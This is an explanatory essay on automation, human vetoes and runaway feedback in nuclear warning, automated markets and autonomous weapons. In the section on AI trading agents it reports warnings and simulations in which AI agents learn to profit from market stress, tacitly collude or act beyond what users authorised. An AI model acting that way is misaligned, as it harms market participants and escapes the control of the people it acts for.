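Weick and Roberts used "collective mind" for the pattern that forms when people fit their actions carefully to one another's. Each person contributes an action, keeps a picture of how everyone's actions join up, and adjusts the action to what the joint task needs at that moment. They called doing this with care "heedful interrelating". Because the collective mind is a pattern of activity, it can weaken within minutes if people grow careless, even though the crew and the equipment stay the same.

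Such a group can also fail even when each member does their job correctly. If the cable crew uses the right setting for the aircraft it expects but has stopped checking which aircraft is approaching, the landing may still end badly. On 3 June 1980 SAC's controller followed his instructions, and the Pentagon's duty officer apparently did too, but neither reaction fitted what NORAD already knew.

The study relies on observation and interviews, and has no measure of heed to compare with accident rates. Its findings may also not apply to nuclear warning, because carrier crews practise their real task every day and see their mistakes at once, while nobody can practise responding to a real nuclear attack.

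### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nuclear forces seemed to favour the high-reliability school, since they had plenty of money, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents. There had been no accidental nuclear war, so Sagan examined near misses to find out what had caused them and what the organisations had learned.

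Scott Sagan's The Limits of Safety describes many near-accidents with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder that was probably a bear and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistakenly reported that Florida was under attack. Test data had therefore contributed to a false alarm 17 years before NORAD's test scenario did so in 1979.

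Perrow's point about backups also held up. In the 1960s, nuclear-armed bombers circled above the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that their crews could tell whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack or a breakdown. One crashed near the base in 1968. Its nuclear weapons did not detonate, but Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft watching over it, which would have looked like an attack. The backup had introduced the risk of a common-mode failure, in which parts fail together because they share a cause.

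Sagan concluded that the evidence gave more support to Perrow. He added a political explanation for why organisations learn so little: blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator protects the people responsible for the design. He also argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley group, which had described how some organisations achieve good safety records and had never claimed that good management makes accidents impossible. Near misses are also hard to interpret. Brown took the November 1979 false alarm as evidence that the system "corrects errors before they cascade", while Sagan took similar events as evidence that luck had played a part.

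NORAD's record of learning from its false alarms is mixed. It changed the format of the filler message, and *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, describes a separate test centre, built for 16 million dollars, that kept software tests off the live computers. Fighters had taken off during the November 1979 false alarm, but none did in June 1980. These were improvements, but they mostly addressed failures that had already happened. GAO accepted that some false alerts could recur because nobody can design for every exception. Its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) records that false events had still not stopped.

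### Why a human veto weakens as machines improve

People disbelieved the computer in all three alarms, and they had practice at it. American posts held 147 conferences on possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, about two a week, and Petrov knew that his satellite system was immature. A better warning system would have produced fewer false alarms, so its operators would have had less practice at overruling it.

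The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to handle whatever the machine cannot. Operators then lose the skills they need because they rarely use them. To take over, they also need to know in detail what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but operators responding to an alarm have no such time to prepare.

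Monitoring has its own difficulty. Even motivated people cannot watch a screen effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. As Wiener had warned, people also can't check a faster machine's decisions as it makes them. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project makes a similar point about the June alarm by imagining that officers had seen an AI program's assessment of the situation instead of a suspicious number. A call to NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the program had reached it. (Researchers have since put AI models themselves into simulated crises.)

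Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students performed a simulated flying task, tracking a target and responding to events on a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce an event on six occasions and gave wrong advice on six others.

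When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the correct reading was in front of them. This tendency to rely on a machine over other evidence is called automation bias.

Despite this result, people can still do better with the aid than without it. Suppose an aid misses 1 event in 100 and its users respond correctly to everything it announces. They will then miss 41 per cent of the events that the aid misses, or about 4 in every 1,000 events overall, compared with 30 in 1,000 for people working alone. The aid helps overall as long as it misses fewer than about 7 events in 100. But its users catch far fewer of the events it misses than people working alone would, and a human veto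 exists only to catch the machine's failures.

In a related experiment from 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained airline pilots, rather than students, in a flight simulator. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two-thirds later remembered supporting evidence that had never appeared.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Operators can practise on simulated faults, but only on faults that somebody has anticipated.

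## Since 1987: automated markets, crashes in minutes and trading halts

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent, which is still its largest one-day percentage fall. Automated markets have failed outright several times, whereas false alarms in nuclear warning networks have so far ended as near misses. Trading records of the more recent market failures show what happened second by second.

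### October 1987: insurance that sold into a falling market

In the 1980s many pension funds tried to limit their losses with a strategy called portfolio insurance. A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares at each level of the market. The fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose. Most of these funds traded index futures, contracts whose price follows a whole share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than trading hundreds of separate shares.

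This was sensible for a single fund, but the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the White House, found that funds worth 60 to 90 billion dollars were following similar rules. A typical model sold more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after the market fell 10 per cent. By Friday 16 October, bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers had pushed prices down by about 10 per cent, so the models required sales of at least 12 billion dollars. The insurers had sold less than 4 billion. Other traders could predict the remaining sales, and some sold ahead of them.

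On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to 4 billion dollars of shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between two markets, bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York, so share prices fell too. Under the insurers' models, lower prices required more sales. After about 2 p.m. many arbitrageurs withdrew because of delays in the New York exchange's order system, and the futures market lost some of its few remaining buyers. The Dow fell almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. Even then, according to the task force, the insurers had sold only a small fraction of what their models required.

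This was slow by later standards. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) explains that the insurers ran their models periodically and traded in batches, so people had hours to interrupt the loop. A week earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had also warned that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. But a fund manager who ignored the model would have given up his own protection without stopping anyone else from selling.

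Regulators disagreed about how much portfolio insurance was to blame. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share trading, thought it had concentrated and accelerated the selling. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which made money from futures trading, said it was one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said the trading records did not fit the theory of a downward spiral. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll pointed out that share prices had crashed around the world, including in countries with little computerised trading. His evidence makes it hard to treat portfolio insurance as the sole cause, but it is less useful for judging whether the strategy made the American fall steeper, which the timing of the sales suggests it did.

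The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price. Each fund had assumed that it would find buyers when it needed them. Among other reforms, the task force recommended circuit breakers, preset rules that halt or slow a system when a measurement crosses a limit. American exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* describes the current version, which halts trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen 7, 13 or 20 per cent.

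### 6 May 2010: a crash in four and a half minutes

By 2010 computers were placing most orders themselves. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for much of the volume but rarely held anything for long. The main contract in the crash of May 6, 2010 was the E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the regulators CFTC and SEC, reconstructs that afternoon.

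| Time (p.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders pass contracts back and forth, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
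| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The automated sale ends |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Before the sale began, traders were nervous about Greek government debt and buyers were scarce. According to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund company. The seller had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using manual trading and several programs. This time it used one program, which was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

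Trading volume was a bad guide to how fast to sell, because it can rise without any new buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600. Something like this happened at 2:45. In 14 seconds high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. By the end of this trading, standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

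A safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). Nobody could have worked out the cause of the crash in that time, but the pause helped because it interrupted the run of trades while new buy orders arrived.

A second crisis affected individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were correct. These pauses worked as designed and were prudent for each firm, but so many firms stopped at about 2:45 that they made the crisis worse, leaving some shares with almost no buyers. Some firms switched to manual trading and could follow only a few of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids, which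 market makers had entered only to satisfy a rule. Some shares sold for a cent, and others for 100,000 dollars. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

### The dispute over what caused it

According to the CFTC and SEC, the automated sale started the chain of events. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the order was only a small part of the day's trading. The regulators' figures also show that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, so it sold the remaining 40,000 or so afterwards, more quickly and while prices were rising. The damage caused by the order must therefore have depended on the state of the market.

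*The Flash Crash*, an analysis of how different kinds of trader behaved, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded as they had on the previous three days, holding small inventories and turning them over quickly. Long-term sellers briefly outnumbered long-term buyers, and other traders would buy the excess only at a much lower price. This is good evidence that the fast traders did not change their behaviour. But behaviour that is harmless on a calm day can still worsen a crash, and the fund's program was responding to the volume these traders generated.

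Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found in 2019 that arbitrage between the E-Mini and a fund tracking the same index had broken down about a minute before the crash, which left the seller with fewer buyers. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that a measure of one-sided trading had signalled trouble at least an hour before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this and found that the measure peaked only afterwards.

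In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, to mislead others about supply. He pleaded guilty the next year. He did this on 6 May but switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders can at most have helped weaken the market. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton had already concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), and later research has mostly supported him.

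### The branching ratio

Whatever the trigger was, the market's own reactions produced most of the fall. The branching ratio is a way to measure such reactions. It is the average number of further events that one event triggers. If the ratio is n, one shock causes n further events on average, each of those causes n more, and so on:

further events in total = n + n² + n³ + … = n ÷ (1 − n)

One shock causes one further event in total at 0.5, and nine at 0.9. At 1 or above, the cascade can sustain itself and the total has no limit. The last column shows the effect of a brake that blocks one trigger in ten.

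| Branching ratio | Further events from one shock | With one trigger in ten blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 8.2 |

A weak brake makes little difference when the ratio is 0.5 but prevents most of the cascade when it is 0.95. Operators get little warning as the ratio approaches 1, because a system at 0.9 still settles after every shock.

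The 1987 figures show how the ratio can reach 1 without anyone changing their rules. With 60 billion dollars insured, and sales of about 2 per cent of a portfolio for each 1 per cent fall in prices, every 1 per cent fall required about 1.2 billion dollars of sales. Suppose sales of this size push prices down by another 0.5 per cent. The ratio of the second fall to the first is then 0.5. If half the buyers leave, so that the same sales push prices down by 1 per cent, the ratio rises to 1.

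How much time a supervisor has depends on both the ratio and how long each event takes to trigger the next. If n is 1.1 and each event takes a second to trigger the next, activity doubles about every 7 seconds. By the delay limit from control theory, a supervisor who makes proportional corrections would then need information no more than about 10 seconds old. If each step took a day, the information could be more than a week old.

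Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette estimated the ratio for the E-Mini in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2012). They used a Hawkes process, a model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks:

rate of price changes = background rate + contributions from earlier price changes

Each price change raises the rate of later changes by an amount that fades with time, and the branching ratio is the average number of further changes that each one directly triggers. They found that the ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007, and to about 0.95 during the flash crash. The ratio showed no similar jump on 27 April 2010, when bad news about Greek debt caused a sharp fall. If they are right, reactions to earlier price changes had come to outnumber reactions to news.

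Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud challenged the trend in 2013. Filimonov and Sornette had used short windows and assumed that each change's influence faded quickly. When Hardiman and his colleagues allowed for slower reactions, they found a ratio close to 1 throughout the period, with no clear rise. They argued that traders had become faster, so the older method picked up more of their reactions. Filimonov and Sornette replied that estimates near 1 can result from faults in the data and the method, such as a background rate that changes over time.

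This last problem is easy to reproduce. Hardiman and Bouchaud later proposed a simple estimate, which compares the average number of events in a long window with the variance of that number:

n ≈ 1 − √(average ÷ variance)

If no event in a market triggers another and news arrives at random, averaging 100 items per window, the variance is also 100 and the formula correctly gives 0. If half the windows are quiet and average 50 items, while the other half are busy and average 150, the overall average is still 100 but the variance rises to 2,600. The formula then gives 0.8, so busy news periods look like a cascade even though no event has triggered another.

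The ratio is therefore better for understanding cascades than for warning of them. Nobody has shown that an exchange could measure it reliably and soon enough to decide when to halt trading.

In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for smaller cascades. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in the same direction, and found 18,520. The pattern of these events changed at durations below about a second. The researchers attributed this to crowds of similar programs competing at speeds people could not match.

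In 2018, Tobias Braun and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for many such spikes. In at least 60 per cent of those they studied, a single large order caused most of the price change by using up the available offers. Such a spike would still be too fast for anyone to supervise, but it can happen without a cascade. Johnson's count therefore shows how often prices moved faster than people could react, but it is much weaker evidence that machines were setting one another off.

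### Knight Capital: one firm, 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital caused a loss of more than 460 million dollars without a chain reaction among competitors. Knight was a large American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

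Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold, and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved that counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check.

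Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders and made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with 3.5 billion dollars of shares it had not meant to buy, and had unintentionally sold another 3.15 billion dollars' worth.

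Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up when the market opened, but took far longer to understand them. The positions went into an account that also collected trades from other sources, and nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen did not show the limits on each account, and it fell behind when volume was high. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while the router went on trading.

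Staff suspected the new code and made matters worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working. The old code then responded to the signal, so those servers began to repeat the fault too. In terms of Ashby's law, the technicians had plenty of possible actions but could not yet match the right one to the fault, although disconnecting the router would have worked without a diagnosis.

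Knight had also had a warning the year before. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a disaster-recovery exercise, and the firm lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that fault, as NORAD had done after its test data appeared as a real attack, but it did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) criticised Knight for reacting so narrowly and announced that the firm had agreed to pay 12 million dollars in the first case under the agency's market access rule.

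### Limits that act before the trade

The rule Knight broke, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Their systems must block clearly erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit, so these orders can be stopped before anyone notices the fault.

Knight had set a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to the router. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed the limit in less than a second. A limit that low might also have occasionally stopped legitimate business, because the account held positions from several sources. A firm-wide limit many times higher would still have stopped the unwanted trading within minutes.

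Pre-trade limits can fail too. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell 58 million dollars of shares created an order for 444 billion dollars. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked 255 billion dollars of it. The remaining 189 billion went to a trading program, which sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares and briefly pushed down European markets before the trader cancelled the order. The software had shown him 711 warnings in a list with only the first 18 lines visible, and he could dismiss them all without scrolling down. The hard block prevented far more harm than the warnings did, but its limit was much too high.

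### Do trading halts calm markets?

Unlike a pre-trade limit, a market-wide halt gives people time to investigate. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it locks them in, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

There were signs that the prospect of a trading halt could prompt selling even before circuit breakers existed. Shortly after 1 p.m. on 19 October 1987, news spread that the SEC's chairman had mentioned a possible "very temporary" halt. Carlson cites reports that traders sold in response because they feared that a closure would trap them. On 27 October 1997, market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading for the first time, and prices fell to the next limit within about 25 minutes of reopening. The SEC thought concern about an early closure might have hastened the fall, though it found no single cause.

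China provided the clearest case of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The index reached both limits that afternoon, the second only minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and acknowledged a magnet effect.

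Hui Chen and colleagues explained the mechanism with a theoretical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In the model, investors who might need to sell later value shares less when a halt is near, so prices fall and become more volatile as the limit approaches. This makes a halt more likely. The Chinese rule made the incentive to sell early unusually strong because, after the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the market until the next day.

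In the United States the first two limits are 6 points apart, at 7 and 13 per cent, and only the third, at 20 per cent, ends trading for the day. The first limit halted trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent on those days and never reached the second limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), published by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, likewise emphasises that markets stayed open and functioning.

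Both groups have an interest in reporting that the system works, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. Still, the American experience shows that a magnet effect need not carry prices from one limit to the next, though four days in a single month are too little evidence to establish much more.

A circuit breaker also depends on accurate measurements. On 24 August 2015 many American shares opened late, so the S&P 500 was calculated partly from Friday's closing prices. The index therefore probably understated the fall, according to *Equity Market Volatility*, an SEC staff research note reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha. It never showed the 7 per cent drop needed to trigger the market-wide breaker, yet the same note reports that more than half of the 41 largest companies lost 10 per cent or more at some point that day.

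Regulators had introduced separate pauses for individual shares after the 2010 crash, and these did take effect that morning, more than 1,200 times, mostly in funds that trade like shares. Arbitrageurs who could not trade a fund, or could not price what it held, had trouble bringing its price back into line with the value of its holdings. As in 2010, pauses that made sense for one security interfered with trading in others.

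### AI trading agents

The programs of 1987 and 2010 followed rules that their owners could write down. AI agents can choose their own steps towards a goal, and trading firms can build many of them on the same few models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that sharing models could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell together under stress, much as the portfolio insurers had. It also warned that an autonomous program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending it.

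Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in February 2025 that agents told to maximise profit could converge on strategies that amount to coordinated manipulation. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have shown in simulations how this could happen. Their trading programs learned by trial and error to keep profits high by holding back from competing, without exchanging messages or being told to collude. Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, and the result depends on the programs having time to learn the same game.

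However, language models herded less than people in a 2025 study by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve. The researchers repeated a classic experiment, with language models as the traders, in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues than human subjects had, though they would herd when explicitly guided towards maximising profit. Agents of this kind could make some bubbles less likely, but the experiment did not test what happens when many agents receive the same clue, or misread it in the same way.

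Regulators have little information about how far such agents already trade on their own. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms described only 2 per cent of their uses of AI as fully autonomous, and that figure covers all their business, not just trading. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised both bodies and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach, and asked for AI-specific stress tests. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without a person's approval or beyond what their users meant to authorise.

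The existing safeguards also apply to these agents. The market access rule covers an order whether a person, a fixed formula or an AI model produced it, and a limit like the one Knight failed to connect would stop a single agent that went wrong. Such a limit would do less to stop a thousand agents at different firms from all selling together, because each firm's orders could stay within its own limit. Only the exchange would see the total, and prices would already be falling by then.

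## Since 2012: weapons that respond to one another and the risk of unintended escalation

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' programs, each following a simple rule, drove the price of a biology book up to about 23.7 million dollars. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy, watched the price climb and worked out the rules. The AI Incident Database keeps his account, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the second program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not have the book and would have had to buy the cheaper copy to fill an order.

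Each rule is harmless if the other seller's price is fixed, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, in every round, so it doubled roughly every three days. If the spiral began near 135 dollars, where the second seller's price ended up afterwards, it took about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to peak. On 19 April the first seller's price dropped to 106.23 dollars, and the other seller's soon followed. Neither program had an upper limit. A limit of 1,000 dollars would have ended the spiral in about nine days.

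Automated weapons could trigger each other in the same way. In an escalation spiral, each party answers another's last action with a stronger one.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, published equations for such spirals in the 1930s. Let x and y be the hostility of two countries, which he measured mainly by their spending on arms:

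dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

The reaction strengths k and l say how strongly each country responds to the other. The restraints a and b stand for cost and fatigue, which pull hostility back down, and g and h are standing grievances. Hostility settles at a steady level only if the product of the reaction strengths is below the product of the restraints:

k × l < a × b

Above that limit it keeps growing. In the table, both restraints are 1.0 and grievances are left out. A cycle, the model's unit of time, is roughly how long one side takes to see what the other has done and respond.

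| Reaction of side A | Reaction of side B | Product | What happens to hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | Doubles about every 3.5 cycles |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | Doubles about every 3 cycles |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | Dies away, halving about every 34 cycles |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 | Dies away within a few cycles |

In the second row, side A responds to each threat only half as strongly, but the exchange still spirals because A's rival reacts so strongly. A country therefore can't tell from its own rules of engagement alone whether it is safe.

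In the first row, if both sides start at the same level, each side's hostility grows at a rate of 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 per cycle, so it doubles about every 0.693 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 cycles. That is 3.5 days if a cycle takes a day and 3.5 seconds if it takes a second. After 20 cycles, hostility is 55 times its starting level. Diplomats have nearly three weeks to prevent this if cycles take a day, but only 20 seconds if they take a second. In this model the same reactions are unstable at any pace, and faster cycles leave less time to stop the spiral. By the delay limit from control theory, a supervisor who makes proportional corrections needs information less than five cycles old, which means less than five days old with daily cycles and less than five seconds old with one-second cycles.

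Richardson's equations closely fitted the arms budgets of the European alliances before 1914, though he had only a few years of data. He also said that they described what people would do if they did not stop to think. That makes them a doubtful model of governments, but a better one of two programs following fixed rules. Nobody has published reaction strengths for real automated weapons, so the equations can show how a spiral would work but not whether one is likely.

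### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, applied this worry to weapons in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Faster reactions are an advantage in battle, so each military has a reason to automate, and another reason once its rival has done so. The rivals' systems first interact in a real crisis, because neither side will let the other test against its software. If one system makes a mistake or reacts to something harmless, the other may respond before any commander knows what has happened. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. He points out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that pause trading in stock markets.

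Escalation can begin without an attack. In the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes how two forecasting programs could reinforce each other's predictions of an attack. One side's program estimates a 70 per cent chance of attack and puts its forces on a defensive footing. The other side's program interprets this as a sign of an imminent attack and prepares in turn, and the first program then counts those preparations as evidence for its forecast.

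There is no public record of a flash war. Exchanges that began with drones have escalated in a similar way, but people decided most of the steps. A paper on The Forge, an Australian military education website, describes one from February 2018. An Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down, then struck the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and in response Israel hit Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. The exchange stopped after Russia intervened.

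The paper argues that drones encourage this because leaders take risks with them that they would not take with a pilot on board. In war games and surveys, however, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that losing a drone drew milder retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. Both effects may be real. The absence of a crew probably made it easier for Iran to decide to shoot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019. But President Trump also called off a retaliatory air strike less than an hour before it was due, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. He could do so because people were still making the decisions and had time to reconsider.

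### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A machine's mistake could start an escalatory spiral. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile homing in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal did not get through. The Patriot crew had very little time and no working link to their headquarters' wider picture, and they fired. On 2 April a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

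The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks that designers had expected, but in the actual campaign Patriots engaged only nine missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries shot down two of their own side's aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. That would be a low error rate for most machines, but two aircraft is a high number relative to the nine missiles engaged.

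The Patriot crews were on the loop, or even in it, and could have held fire. But they had no reliable way to check the classification in the time available, and automation bias made them more likely to accept it.

Neither shootdown escalated, because the victims were allies and the result was an inquiry. A rival power that lost an aircraft in a crisis would have to guess whether the attack was deliberate. The paper on The Forge gives the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. It blames the ship's automated Aegis system for identifying the airliner as a fighter. But the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and that crew members under stress had reported it as descending towards them. Iran's leaders treated the shootdown as deliberate, and Ayatollah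 Khomeini urged Iranians to fight America. However, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, so the case is poor evidence that such mistakes lead to escalation.

### What American policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, although people often read it that way. A weapon may choose and attack targets by itself if it stays within the time and area its commander intended, and stops or asks for instructions when it can't.

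Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use. The directive exempts systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, which is roughly what Patriot does. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in an urgent case. The directive is a departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress.

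Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton still treat the directive as current policy in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, written after President Trump's 2025 order to remove barriers to AI. They object that such rules govern one side's weapons, while a flash war would arise between two sides. Both militaries could comply fully with such a directive and still have reaction strengths whose product is too high. In their example, a program warns that Russian tanks are entering the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and offers several responses. A commander with minutes to choose and no time to verify the warning would probably defer to the program.

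### Why one side's halt may not be enough

In Richardson's model, one side can end the escalation by ceasing to react. If both sides have a reaction strength of 1.2 and a hostility of 100, and one stops reacting, the other side's hostility rises to about 102 and then falls to 23 within three cycles, because that side has less and less to respond to. The booksellers' spiral ended in much the same way.

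Unlike the second bookseller's program, which only followed the first, an enemy usually has goals of its own. If it is fighting for territory, it could take advantage of an opponent whose weapons have stopped firing. It may also doubt that the halt is real, and missiles already in the air will arrive whatever either side decides. Each side would therefore prefer the other to stop first. A stock exchange avoids this problem by halting every trader at once. Brown and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody has that power over a battlefield.

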